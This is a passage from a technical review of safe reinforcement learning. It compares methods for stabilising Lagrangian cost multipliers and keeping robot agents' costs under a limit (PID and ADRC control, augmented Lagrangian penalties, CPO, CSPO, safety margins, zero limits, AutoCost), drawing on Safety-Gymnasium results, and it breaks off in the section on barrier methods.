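With any of these controllers, the right multiplier depends on the units of reward. If the two routes paid 100 and 60 instead of 10 and 6, the best policy would be the same, but the correct multiplier would be 1 instead of 0.1. To keep the same learning behavior, the designer would have to multiply all three gains and the multiplier's starting value by ten. The balance between reward and cost can also change within a single run as the agent gets better at the task.

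Stooke and colleagues solved this by rescaling the cost part of the policy update. The gradient of an objective, written ∇, is the direction in which a change to the network's weights raises that objective fastest, and its length measures how fast. Their policy update follows

(1 − u)·∇J_R − u·s·∇J_C

where u = λ/(1 + λ) is the weight on cost, and s is the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes s ten times as large, so both parts of the update grow together and the balance between them stays the same. At λ = 1, reward and cost have equal influence.

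In theory, this also makes the correct multiplier 1 in every task with a binding limit. At the best permitted policy, the two parts of the update must cancel. Since ∇J_R and s·∇J_C have the same length, the two parts cancel only if 1 − u = u, which means λ = 1. In practice this is only roughly true. Spoor and colleagues used the same kind of rescaling, but their estimates of the correct multiplier ranged from 0.07 to 7.95. Noise is probably one reason, because it makes measured gradients longer.

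Stooke and colleagues tested the rescaling on PointGoal1 with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, using a K_I of 0.001 and a K_P of 0.1. Without the rescaling, the three runs behaved very differently. Multiplying rewards by ten had the same effect as dividing the gains by ten, and the multiplier had not reached its full value when training ended. With the rescaling, the curves for cost, return and multiplier were nearly identical. Results on DoggoGoal2 were similar.

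They also tried measuring the influence of reward and cost by how far each would move the policy's action probabilities. This also worked, but the results varied more between runs.

The controller still depends on the cost scale after the rescaling, because the error is in units of cost. If a task's costs and limit are both ten times as large, the same gains produce multipliers ten times as large, although the correct multiplier is still about 1. Gains tuned for a limit of 25 may therefore need to be changed for a limit of 400.

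### Later comparisons with PPO-Lagrangian

In Ji and colleagues' comparison of training costs on 46 tasks, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier entered the "Strongly Unsafe" band less often than PPO-Lagrangian and spent more of its training in the safe range. Its rewards during training were similar.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the multiplier rising much faster at the start of training, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of damping. The PID gains were 0.1 for K_P and 0.01 for both K_I and K_D. By the rule above, a first batch with a cost of 50 and a limit of 25 gives a multiplier of at least 2.5 + 0.25 = 2.75. SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian, which uses Adam, would have a multiplier of about 0.036 after the same batch.

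Safer training did not lead to final costs closer to the limit. On the 26 tasks discussed earlier, the PID version's final cost was within 20% of the limit on four, more than 20% above it on nine and more than 20% below it on 13. The corresponding counts for PPO-Lagrangian were six, six and 14. All five of the PID version's Circle results in this set were more than 20% above the limit.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: cost | PID version: return | PID version: cost |
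|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 2.47 |
| PointCircle1 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.72 | 2.09 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.47 | 1.50 | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| HopperVelocity | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 0.57 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Returns are relative to ordinary PPO, and costs are multiples of the limit. On the two velocity tasks, the PID version was better on both return and cost. On CarGoal1 it was worse on both, with almost no return and a cost about 2.5 times the limit (61.71 against 25). Because Ji and colleagues used one set of gains for every task, such failures may reflect poor tuning for that task rather than a general weakness of PID control.

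OmniSafe's comparison on four tasks also favors PID control, whose cost extremes were much smaller than PPO-Lagrangian's, although the plots leave out the worst outliers.

*Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference, even after considerable tuning, between PID control and the plain Lagrangian method based on TRPO, an older relative of PPO. On a car-and-goal task, the average cost during training was 13.72 with PID control and 16.65 without it, at the same return. But the 99th percentile of cost was 83 with PID control and 64.07 without it. An agent trained without any constraint had an average cost of only 19.88 on this task, so neither method had much cost to remove.

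### Sensitivity to the gains

PID control replaces one learning rate with three gains. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes another safe-learning method, lists the additional tuning as the main drawback of PID control. In Stooke and colleagues' sweeps, however, the proportional term made the exact value of K_I matter less. Sohrabi and colleagues found the same in their classification problem, where a higher K_P widened the range of K_I values that worked.

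K_P can still be too low or too high. In Sohrabi and colleagues' image-recognition task, the overshoot shrank steadily as K_P increased, but the largest values left the networks over the limit at the end of training. In another of their tasks, where a classifier had to treat demographic groups equally, the proportional term amplified noise in the measured constraint and made the multiplier unstable. Heavy smoothing fixed this. None of their experiments used reinforcement learning, but the cost of a small batch of episodes is similarly noisy. Ji and colleagues also warn that in Safety-Gymnasium a large K_P makes the multiplier oscillate and a large K_D makes it react to noise.

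*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), which proposes a rival controller, tested different values of K_D. On CarPush, the agent violated the constraint most often at the smallest value, 0.001, where it did so 99.80% of the time, compared with 50.55% at 1. On CarButton, it violated the constraint more than 99% of the time at every value tested, but the average cost ranged from 68.29 at a K_D of 0.1 to 114.33 at 1, the largest value.

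These results show that the gain can matter a great deal, but they are a poor guide to how well PID control can work, because the agents had barely learned either task. Their average reward was between −2.26 and 0.21 in every case.

Published gains are also hard to transfer to other implementations. Stooke and colleagues' settings include the smoothing and a cost scaling of 1/10, and other programs may use neither. A K_I of 0.0001 was at the lower end of the range that worked for them, but Spoor and colleagues' PI agents used the same value and ended with costs of up to 2.75 times the limit.

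### A test in a changing environment

Baelde tested whether a proportional term prevents the resonance that a regular cycle in the environment can cause. The test used the one-step problem from the previous section, with a step-size ratio of 100 and five cycle lengths. The plain Lagrangian agent's multiplier settled into the large oscillation in 29 of 50 runs. With a K_P of 1 and no derivative term, this happened in 2 of 50.

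The benefit was much larger than the linear theory had predicted. In that theory, the proportional term doubled the mismatch that the loop could tolerate, from 15% to 30%, but the actual mismatch was 40%. Baelde had therefore predicted before the runs that at least six of the ten runs at the most dangerous frequency would oscillate, but none did.

The explanation is the floor that keeps the multiplier from going below zero, which the linear theory leaves out. The cycle makes the measured cost rise and fall, which pushes the multiplier up and down directly, in addition to any resonance. Without the floor, this push alone would move the multiplier by 0.77 in either direction around its correct value of 0.70. The floor cuts off the bottom of each swing, which disrupts the slower oscillation before it can build up. When Baelde simulated the loop with the proportional term, every run oscillated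 at the most dangerous frequency without the floor, compared with four of ten with it.

The proportional term recovered only about a quarter of the return lost to the cycle at that frequency, raising the return from 0.227 to 0.232. It suppressed the resonance, but the multiplier still rose and fell with every cycle. The agent whose cost critic received the phase of the cycle reached 0.238. Baelde recommends combining the proportional term with a shared cost estimate.

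## Other methods for steadying the multiplier

PID control changes how the multiplier responds to the measured cost. Other methods move the target during training, add a penalty to the objective, or restrict each policy step. Most still steer average cost to the limit, but some leave it slightly above or well below.

### A moving target and an estimated disturbance

If training starts at a cost of 75 and the limit is 25, a PID controller reacts to the whole excess of 50 in the first batch. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and moves smoothly to the limit. ADRC stands for active disturbance rejection control, an alternative to PID that Jingqing Han introduced in 1998. The target at time t is

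r(t) = d + [(J_0 − d) + (v_0 + c_r(J_0 − d))·t]·exp(−c_r·t)

where J_0 is the starting cost, v_0 is its initial rate of change, and c_r sets how fast the target moves. If J_0 is 75, v_0 is zero, c_r is 0.1 and time counts policy updates, the target is about 62 after ten updates, 45 after 20 and 30 after 40. A cost of 60 is therefore acceptable at the tenth update but too high at the twentieth. For an agent that starts at a cost of 5, the target rises from 5 to 25, so early in training the controller penalizes costs that are within the limit.

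The controller also estimates a disturbance. It treats the cost like an object with momentum, which the multiplier pushes down while a force f pushes it up or down:

J_C″ = f − λ

The force f stands for everything that moves the cost except the multiplier, including the agent's growing skill, changes in layout and noise. The program cannot measure f directly, so it infers a value from the multiplier and the observed movement of the cost. The estimate moves towards f at a rate proportional to the gap between them and to a gain, ω. A large ω makes the estimate faster but more sensitive to noise. The program adds the estimate to the multiplier to cancel the effect of f.

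Written out in full, the update is PID control around a moving target:

λ = K_P(J_C − r) + K_I·(sum of J_C − r) + K_D(J_C′ − r′) − r″

The three gains are K_P = k_p + ωk_d, K_I = ωk_p and K_D = k_d + ω. The designer chooses k_p and k_d, and the program computes ω during training from the fluctuations in cost.

The method can produce much larger controller gains than the PID baseline. In the experiments, k_p was 0.1 and k_d was 0.01. The method requires ω to exceed (L_1 − k_p)/k_d, where L_1 is an estimate of how strongly the disturbance depends on the cost. If L_1 is 1, ω must be above 90, which makes K_I at least 9 and K_D at least 90, compared with 0.01 for both in the PID baseline. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from larger gains rather than from the disturbance estimate.

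An ablation on RacecarGoal, a task in which a racing car must reach goals, suggests that both the gains and the moving target matter. The full method with PPO exceeded the limit in 33% of training episodes, compared with 79% for PID control. One variant fixed the gains at the baseline's values, and another fixed the target at the limit. Their rates were 54% and 65%, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which rate belongs to which variant. On CarButton, fixing the target made almost no difference.

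### Tracing the reported reductions

*Enhance the Safety* reports reductions of up to 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. It does not identify the comparison behind them, but all three match one result against PID control from a tuning experiment with PPO on RacecarGoal, which used a k_p of 0.01 instead of the default 0.1. An appendix table lists the same result under TRPO on CarPush instead, where the baseline was better and the reductions would be much smaller.

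| Comparison with PID control | Violation rate | Violation size | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on RacecarGoal, k_p = 0.01 | 74% lower | 89% lower | 67% lower |
| The same result, read as TRPO on CarPush | 47% lower | 48% lower | 30% lower |
| PPO on RacecarGoal, default settings, five seeds | 35% lower | 55% lower | 39% lower |

Results at the default settings give a better idea of the typical benefit. On the eight tasks with the Car and Racecar robots, ADRC with PPO reduced the violation rate by 17% to 60% and average cost by 13% to 50% relative to PID control. ADRC helped less consistently with DDPG, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. On CarCircle, the DDPG agents exceeded the limit in 51.5% of episodes with ADRC and 39.8% with PID control.

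The method also needs some tuning. With PPO on CarPush, raising k_p to 1 gave a violation rate of 86%, compared with 67% for PID control and 46% for the plain Lagrangian method.

These averages cover all of training, so a lower average doesn't necessarily mean that the agent ends below the limit. On six of the eight Car and Racecar tasks, ADRC's training average with PPO was still above 25, so ADRC mainly reduced how far the average exceeded the limit.

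Tests of the final policies on two velocity tasks do show costs below the limit of 25:

| Task and algorithm | PID: return | PID: cost | ADRC: return | ADRC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, PPO | 30.10 | 22.44 | 29.39 | 16.77 |
| Swimmer, TRPO | 28.72 | 21.34 | 36.32 | 19.03 |
| Hopper, PPO | 1,466 | 48.20 | 1,520 | 8.20 |
| Hopper, TRPO | 1,038 | 18.70 | 1,384 | 12.90 |

In three of the four cases, ADRC had a higher return as well as a lower cost. In the fourth, RCPO on HalfCheetah, controlling the multiplier with ADRC left some of the cost allowance unused but also lowered the return. The final cost fell from 15.0 to 10.2 and the return from 2,297 to 1,642.

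These low costs conflict with the method's theory, in which the cost converges to d. The derivative term may explain them. Noise makes this term positive on average, as in PID control, and with a large K_D this could keep the multiplier above its correct value even after the running total has dropped to zero.

A test on CarCircle gave a result closer to the theory. Over one episode of 5,000 steps, the final policy committed 496 violations with the plain Lagrangian method, 320 with PID control and 132 with ADRC. At the usual rate of 25 per 1,000 steps, the limit would allow 125, so the ADRC agent, the safest of the three, was just above the limit.

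### A quadratic penalty

The augmented Lagrangian method, which is decades older than safe reinforcement learning, adds a penalty on the square of the violation. Write e for the excess cost, J_C − d, and ρ for the penalty's strength. The policy then maximizes

J_R − [max(0, λ + ρe)² − λ²]/(2ρ)

The effective penalty for one more unit of cost is max(0, λ + ρe), which is higher than λ when the cost is over the limit and lower when the cost is under it. After the policy update, the algorithm sets the multiplier to this value.

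The penalty breaks the tie that makes the exact learner in the two-route example cycle forever. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the multiplier starts at zero. The learner takes the shortcut more often until the effective multiplier reaches 0.1, where the two routes are equally good. This happens at an excess of 1, which is an average cost of 26. The multiplier then becomes 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is the correct value, and the next policy has a cost of exactly 25, where the learner stays.

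When the cost is at the limit, e is zero and the effective multiplier is λ, so the penalty does not change the solution. The effective multiplier also changes while the policy is being optimized, whereas the proportional term in PID control does not change until the next batch.

The best-known version for safe reinforcement learning is APPO, an augmented form of PPO that Dai and colleagues published in 2023. *CSPO* compares it with 11 other methods on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five seeds each and averaging results over the last 100 rounds of training. APPO's cost was between 23.1 and 25.3 on seven of the eight tasks where its result is legible. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was within 2 units of the limit on five of those eight. APPO's final return was higher than PPO-Lagrangian's on only three of the eight, so the penalty brought the cost closer to the limit but did not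 generally improve the policy.

### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight in every state, even though some states are much more dangerous than others. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network that produces a separate multiplier for each state. Their method, ALaM, also constrains each state separately instead of constraining the average.

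Earlier multiplier networks oscillated even more than single multipliers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how a network generalizes. Raising the multiplier inside a hazard also raises it in safe places nearby. When the policy stops visiting a hazard, the network can lose the penalty that belongs there.

ALaM combines two remedies. The policy update uses the quadratic penalty, applied state by state. The multiplier network then learns by regression, which means that training adjusts it to match a calculated target in each sampled state x:

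target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

Here F(x) is the predicted future cost from that state, minus the tolerance. The older approach nudges the network's weights in the direction of the violation, so the resulting change in the multiplier depends on the network's shape, whereas regression specifies that change directly. The program also raises ρ by 1% whenever violations are too large for the current penalty, up to a maximum of 5.

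Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM with SAC on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 4 million steps. In their learning curves, a standard Lagrangian method and an older multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID control and a version of APPO were steadier but often had lower returns. ALaM kept oscillation and cost low. When the researchers replaced ALaM's regression with the older update, oscillation increased, so the quadratic penalty alone does not explain the improvement.

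The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As the robot's speed increased, the multiplier rose around an obstacle, because a faster robot needs more room to brake, and fell inside the obstacle, because a faster robot leaves sooner.

ALaM's low costs come from a much stricter constraint. It limits the discounted future cost from each state to 0.1, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the cost were spread evenly over time, this would permit about 1 unsafe step in 1,000, compared with 25 in 1,000 under the usual limit.

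Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy the sequence settles on is optimal. The proof assumes that return is concave in the policy, that cost is convex in it, and that the networks can represent the required functions exactly. The first two assumptions generally fail in reinforcement learning, so the proof is more useful for understanding the design than for predicting how a trained robot will behave.

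### Guarantees for the last checkpoint

Lu and colleagues prove that dual descent, which works in three stages, guarantees that the last checkpoint of a practical run is close to optimal. None of the methods described so far has this guarantee.

1. With the multiplier fixed, the program solves the penalized problem almost completely. An entropy bonus keeps the best policy from jumping between routes as the multiplier changes.

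2. It measures the cost and updates the multiplier to (1 − ημ)λ + η(J_C − d), keeping the result between zero and a fixed maximum. The small constant μ shrinks the multiplier a little each time. The program then returns to the first stage.

3. When the multiplier has settled, the program solves the penalized problem once more and outputs that policy.

This policy's return is within a chosen error ε of the best permitted return, and its cost exceeds the limit by at most ε, up to constant factors. The number of policy-gradient steps grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many steps.

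Solving the penalized problem before every multiplier update is impractical for large tasks, so Lu and colleagues also analyse a version with one policy step per multiplier update, as in an ordinary primal-dual method. The number of steps it needs to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε⁵, or as 1/ε^3.5 if the first policy is already nearly optimal for the first multiplier. Halving the error takes 32 times as many steps in the general case and about 11 times as many with such a first policy.

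The guarantee requires that some policy exist that stays strictly within the limit. The main proofs also assume finitely many states and actions and an exact value for each policy. An extension covers policies that depend in a simple way on a fixed set of features, but not neural networks like those used in Safety Gym.

Earlier guarantees had other restrictions. Ding and colleagues published two methods in 2023, each for a single constraint. The first adds regularization and needs about 1/ε⁶ steps. The second is optimistic, meaning that each update extrapolates from the latest change in the gradient. It converges much faster in theory, but its rate depends on constants that can be arbitrarily large. Both proofs assume that an episode can begin in any state. ReLOAD, an optimistic method that Moskovitz and colleagues published the same year, avoids this assumption but has no stated convergence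 rate.

Optimism is closely related to PID control. An optimistic multiplier update replaces the current excess e_k with 2e_k − e_(k−1), which equals e_k plus its latest change. As long as the multiplier stays above its floor of zero, these updates add up to PI control with equal proportional and integral gains. Optimistic methods extrapolate the policy update in the same way.

Shrinking the multiplier, as dual descent does, slightly changes where the cost settles. The update in the second stage leaves the multiplier unchanged only when

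J_C = d + μλ

With a μ of 0.1 and a multiplier of 2.5, the cost settles at 25.25 instead of 25. A smaller μ reduces this excess but slows convergence. In the theory, μ is proportional to ε, so the excess is part of the permitted error.

### Changing the policy step

At each iteration, CPO, which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward advantage, subject to two conditions. The new policy must stay close to the old one, within what researchers call a trust region, and its predicted cost must be within the limit:

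J_C(old policy) + (average cost advantage of the new policy)/(1 − γ) ≤ d

CPO can exceed the cost limit even after meeting it, because its predictions are inexact. It estimates advantages from a finite batch of data, in states that the old policy visited, and replaces the true cost with a linear approximation. The search for high reward also tends to favour policies whose cost CPO underestimates.

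CPO keeps no running total of past excess, so it cannot correct a persistent error in its cost predictions. Suppose each new policy costs 5 more than predicted. CPO measures a cost of 30, plans a reduction to 25, and gets 30 again. With PPO-Lagrangian, the same excess would keep raising the multiplier until the cost came down.

The comparison in *CSPO* fits this explanation. With a cost limit of 25, CPO's final cost was above the limit on CarButton (33.3), Hopper (28.1) and CarGoal (27.4), but only 18.3 on Humanoid. PPO-Lagrangian's final cost was 25.8 on CarButton, 22.6 on Hopper, 26.8 on CarGoal and 25.5 on Humanoid.

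CSPO itself keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a correction to the policy update whenever the cost is over the limit. The correction depends on how sensitive the cost is to the policy's weights. If a small change in the weights alters the cost a lot, a large correction would overshoot. The effective price of cost is

λ + α·max(0, J_C − d)/‖∇J_C‖²

where ‖∇J_C‖ is the length of the cost gradient and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove.

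In the two-route example, the cost changes by 40 as the shortcut probability goes from 0 to 1. An agent that always takes the shortcut is over the limit by 15, so removing the whole excess means lowering the probability by 15/40 = 0.375, to the correct value of 0.625. With α at 0.3, the target cost is 35.5 instead of the limit. Without the division by 40², the change computed from the same penalty would be 1,600 times as large.

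The correction is zero at the limit, and *CSPO* proves that adding it preserves the solutions of the original problem. On the four navigation tasks, the final costs were between 23.4 and 24.4. The returns were 23.8 on PointGoal and 10.2 on PointButton, compared with 21.8 and 9.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. These gains are modest, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The method still depends on α, which was 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion.

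Agents took longer to recover from a violation when the cost was more sensitive to the policy. On Humanoid, recovery took an average of 2.3 rounds of training in the least sensitive cases and 6.2 in the most sensitive. The agents kept about 99% or more of their return in both groups.

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses a different part of the cycle, the renewed rise in cost after the multiplier falls. It adds a safety-guiding policy constraint to algorithms such as SAC and TD3, which keeps some pressure on the policy after it has become safe.

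For each state in a training batch, the program generates several small random changes to the policy's action. It uses the cost critic to predict the cost of each altered action, then selects the change that best balances low predicted violation against small size. Training then pulls the policy towards the selected action. If the critic predicts that the original action is safe, the program selects no change and the pull disappears. A separate multiplier controls the strength of the pull and keeps its value, so the pull returns at once if the policy becomes unsafe again. The altered actions serve only as training examples, and the robot never executes them directly.

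Liu and colleagues report fewer violations and smaller cost oscillations on Safety-Gymnasium, with similar or better returns. They also prove that the extra constraint leaves the best policy unchanged if that policy already satisfies it.

That condition can fail because the extra constraint compares each action's predicted cost with the limit, while the original constraint applies only to the average cost. In the two-route example, the best policy often takes the shortcut, whose cost is over the limit. If the detour is among the candidates, the method will keep pulling the agent towards it. Only the policy that always takes the detour satisfies the extra constraint, and its cost is 0.

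### Where the cost settles

Terms added to the plain multiplier rule steady the path without moving its resting point at d, provided they vanish at the limit.

| Method | Where the cost should settle |
|---|---|
| ADRC-Lagrangian | At d, after following a moving target |
| Augmented Lagrangian, including APPO | At d |
| ALaM | Within a separate tolerance in each state |
| Optimistic primal-dual methods | At d |
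| Dual descent with a shrinking multiplier | At d + μλ |
| CPO | At or below d, plus any persistent prediction error |
| CSPO | At d |
| SGPC | At d, or lower if the best policy relies on costly actions |

These resting points assume that the limit is binding and the multiplier has settled. On Hopper, CSPO had a final cost of 7.1 and a return of 1,692. Spoor and colleagues' gradient-updated agents had almost the same return, 1,683, at a cost of 24.5. The two experiments used different code, but the similar returns suggest that a method can stay far below the cost limit on Hopper without losing much reward.

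## Lower limits, zero limits and barriers

A steadier multiplier still brings the average cost to the limit d, so about half of the late checkpoints in a run will be slightly over it. To keep nearly all of them below the limit, a designer has to change the training target by training to a lower limit, setting the limit to zero, or adding a penalty that grows as the cost approaches the limit.

### Training to a lower limit

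The designer trains with a limit of d′ = d − m, where m is the safety margin, and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The average cost then settles at d′.

Suppose the limit in use is 25 and the average costs of late checkpoints vary around d′ with a standard deviation of 5. If the variation is roughly normal, 95% of checkpoints have a cost below d′ + 1.645 × 5, or about d′ + 8. A margin of 8 therefore keeps about 95% of them under 25:

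| Margin | Training limit | Checkpoints over 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50% |
| 5 | 20 | 16% |
| 8 | 17 | 5% |
| 12 | 13 | 1% |

The relevant variation is in the policies' true average costs, which vary less than the measured costs. With batches of 30 episodes and a standard error of 3.5, the measured costs in this example would have a standard deviation of 6.1. A designer who used that figure would choose a margin of 10 instead of 8.

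A margin lowers the average cost but doesn't cap the cost of any single episode. At a training limit of 17, the two-route agent still takes the shortcut in 42.5% of episodes, and each of those has a cost of 40.

Differences between training runs can require a much larger margin. On HalfCheetahVelocity, the final cost had a standard deviation of about 15 between seeds, so the same calculation gives a margin of 25, equal to the cost limit itself. Spoor and colleagues ask whether this variability means practitioners should train to stricter limits, but they do not answer the question.

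*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* calculates the margin from the data instead of leaving it to the designer. Its method requires

measured cost + β + ε ≤ d

The term β allows for chance in a finite batch. The term ε allows for the fact that short parallel runs start in situations that earlier policies produced. If both allowances are large enough, the true average cost is within the limit with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. One part of β is

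7R·ln(2/δ)/(3(E − 1))

where E is the number of parallel environments and R is the most that one environment can contribute to the estimate, which is 1,000 for an episode of 1,000 steps. With δ at 5%, this part alone is about 297 for 30 environments and 2.1 for 4,096. A strict guarantee of this kind is therefore useful only with thousands of simulated robots. The rule based on the standard deviation gives a much smaller margin because it assumes a normal distribution, while the guarantee holds for any distribution of costs within the range.

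### The price of a margin

A margin of m lowers the best return by roughly m times the slope of the return-cost frontier. In the two-route example the slope is 0.1, so a margin of 8 lowers the best return from 8.5 to 7.7.

Spoor and colleagues' results at cost limits of 10 and 25 give rough estimates of how much return a margin would lose on real tasks. On PointGoal1, where return rises by about one unit per unit of cost, a margin of 8 would lose about 8 of 22.83 units of return, or 35%. The loss would be about 39% on PointButton1 and 42% on PointPush1. On PointCircle1 the margin would lose no return, since the agents trained to a limit of 10 had as much return as those trained to 25.

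These estimates assume a constant slope between the two limits. In theory, the frontier gets steeper as cost falls, so the first units of margin reduce reward the least, and a margin of 8 should reduce it slightly less than estimated here. For the same reason, the multiplier at the original limit gives only a lower bound on the lost reward.

An upper bound follows from mixing policies. If some policy has a cost of c₀, below the limit, an agent can follow it in a fraction m/(d − c₀) of episodes and follow the best permitted policy in the rest. This lowers the average cost by at least m when the best policy is at the limit, and it loses

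m/(d − c₀) × (difference in return between the two policies)

In the two-route example, the bound equals the actual loss of 0.8. The example also shows why a margin can cause a large loss when even the safest policy is close to the limit.

### Margins that shrink during training

Theorists have used this bound to design margins that prevent violations at little cost in return. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, studied small problems in which the agent has to learn how the environment works. In one of their algorithms, a primal-dual method, the policy for episode k must satisfy

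J_C + ε_k ≤ d

where the margin ε_k shrinks roughly as 1/√k. Without a margin, estimation errors and the slow response of the multiplier could let the total excess cost grow in proportion to √K over K episodes. The margins also add up to an amount proportional to √K, and the algorithm makes them just large enough to cancel this growth. The total excess then stays below a constant, however long the run.

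The total return lost also grows as √K, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. A run 100 times as long has about a tenth of the average loss. But the guarantee covers only soft violation, in which episodes below the limit offset episodes above it.

Their other algorithm keeps the policy within the limit in every episode, with high probability, but the designer must supply a safe policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. The agent first follows this policy to collect data. The algorithm inflates each cost estimate to allow for uncertainty, and this allowance shrinks as the data accumulate. Once the safe policy's inflated estimate falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit, the algorithm starts choosing the most promising policy whose inflated estimate is within the limit.

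The waiting time can be long. In a problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, where the safe policy's cost is one unit below the limit, the main factor in the bound is 5⁸, or about 390,000 episodes. The algorithm also relies on linear programming, which is impractical for tasks like PointGoal1.

A known safe policy is hard to do without. Zhou and colleagues list three earlier methods with zero hard violation, all of which assume that the designer knows some safe actions in advance. Hard violation can grow as √K in the two listed methods that don't make this assumption.

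If only the final policy has to be safe, it is enough that a strictly safe policy exists. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, tighten the constraint by a fixed amount κ, chosen smaller for longer runs. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the tightening lowers the return by at most κ/φ, where φ is the distance between the strictly safe policy and the limit. They prove that the final policy can be within ε of the best return with no expected violation, and that the number of samples required grows roughly as 1/ε². The best earlier method with a zero-violation guarantee needed about 1/ε⁵ samples.

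"Expected" here means averaged over the randomness of training, so a single run can still produce a policy that exceeds the limit. The method also assumes a simulator that can start from any state. Bai and colleagues tested it on a queue that holds up to five customers, where the agent controls the arrival and service rates, and averaged the results over 200 runs. With the tightening, both constraints were satisfied with a margin, and the return was similar to the return without tightening. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm* (2022) applies the same idea to policy-gradient training, which is closer to PPO-Lagrangian.

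### A limit of zero

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a positive limit is the wrong goal when any unsafe event would be catastrophic. A limit such as 25 suits costs like battery use or wear, but no collision with a person is acceptable. Because costs are never negative, an average cost of zero means that every episode also has zero cost, apart from events of probability zero.

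With d = 0, PPO-Lagrangian's update becomes λ + ηJ_C, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. In the two-route example, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a multiplier that starts at zero, each batch of shortcuts adds 0.04. An exact learner takes the shortcut for three batches, which brings the multiplier to 0.12. It then switches to the detour and never switches back, because a batch of detours leaves the multiplier unchanged. Its return is 6, compared with 8.5 at a limit of 25.

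A neural network never gives the shortcut a probability of exactly zero. If the agent still takes it in 1% of episodes, the average cost is 0.4 and the multiplier keeps rising. The rising multiplier does no harm when the only alternative is a safe detour. In a harder task, where more cost remains, it has the same effect as an unreachable limit. Reward counts for less and less in training, and the agent could stop learning its task before it becomes completely safe.

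When the cost limit is zero, adding a safety margin makes the limit negative, which no policy can meet. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested negative limits in Safety Gym tasks. With a limit of zero, both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO kept some violations after training had converged. CPO came close to zero violations at a limit of −0.1 and reached zero at −1, but lost much of its return. An impossible limit makes CPO ignore reward and only reduce cost. PPO-Lagrangian behaved about the same at negative limits as at zero. This is unsurprising if the program updates the multiplier with Adam, because Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gap between cost and limit.

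### Why violations remained in AutoCost

He and colleagues trace the remaining violations to the cost function. The agent receives a cost only after it has entered a hazard, so it gets no warning as it approaches. As it becomes safer, its batches also contain fewer violations to learn from.

They tested this explanation by assigning a cost to every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard. PPO-Lagrangian then came close to zero violations with a satisfactory return, while CPO reached zero quickly but lost a lot of return. When they also subtracted cost for steps away from the hazard, neither algorithm reached zero. The total cost over an episode then depended only on the robot's first and last distances from a hazard, so the robot could cross hazards in between without raising it.

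AutoCost automatically searches for a better cost function. A neural network with 41 parameters takes the robot's hazard sensor readings as input and outputs an extra cost, called the intrinsic cost, which AutoCost adds to the original one.

1. The program creates 50 networks with random parameters.

2. It trains one PPO-Lagrangian agent and one CPO agent with each network, which makes 100 training runs per round.

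3. It keeps the 10% of networks whose agents had the lowest original cost. If more than 10% led to zero violations, it keeps those with the highest return.

4. It makes random changes to these networks to produce the next round.

No network in the first round led to zero violations, but a growing number did in later rounds. He et al. ran the search on a task in which the Point robot must reach goals among hazards, then tested the best network on other tasks. With this network, both algorithms reached zero violations when the robot had to push a box, when pillars replaced the hazards and when the Car robot replaced Point. With the Doggo robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations while learning the task. The intrinsic cost also lowered return.

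The network had learned to assign a cost to being next to a hazard. This adds a safety margin in space, whereas lowering d adds a margin to the total cost. The combined cost never fell to the limit of zero, but the original cost did, so the agents could satisfy the original constraint while still violating the stricter one.

A hand-made margin three times the normal size also eliminated violations, but gave much less return than the learned cost. Another size might do better, since He and colleagues tried only a few. A policy with no violations in an experiment may still be unsafe. If 300 test episodes contain no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level.

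Wagner and colleagues address a different weakness of training with a zero limit. In their example, an agent can earn a reward only by entering a state where one of its two actions is dangerous. The best policy enters that state and takes the safe action. CPO, however, reduces cost in the fastest way, which includes entering less often. If the agent enters half the time at the start of training, its return never exceeds half of the best policy's return.

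SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible, which leaves room to improve reward. In problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealized version provably reaches the lowest possible cost and the best return at that cost. For the practical version, the only proven result is that small enough steps reduce cost and, under further conditions, do not reduce return.

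### Logarithmic barriers

A barrier makes cost more expensive before the agent reaches the limit. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, adapted the idea from interior-point methods, a standard family of optimization algorithms. Their method, interior-point policy optimization, uses PPO to maximize

J_R + ln(d − J_C)/t

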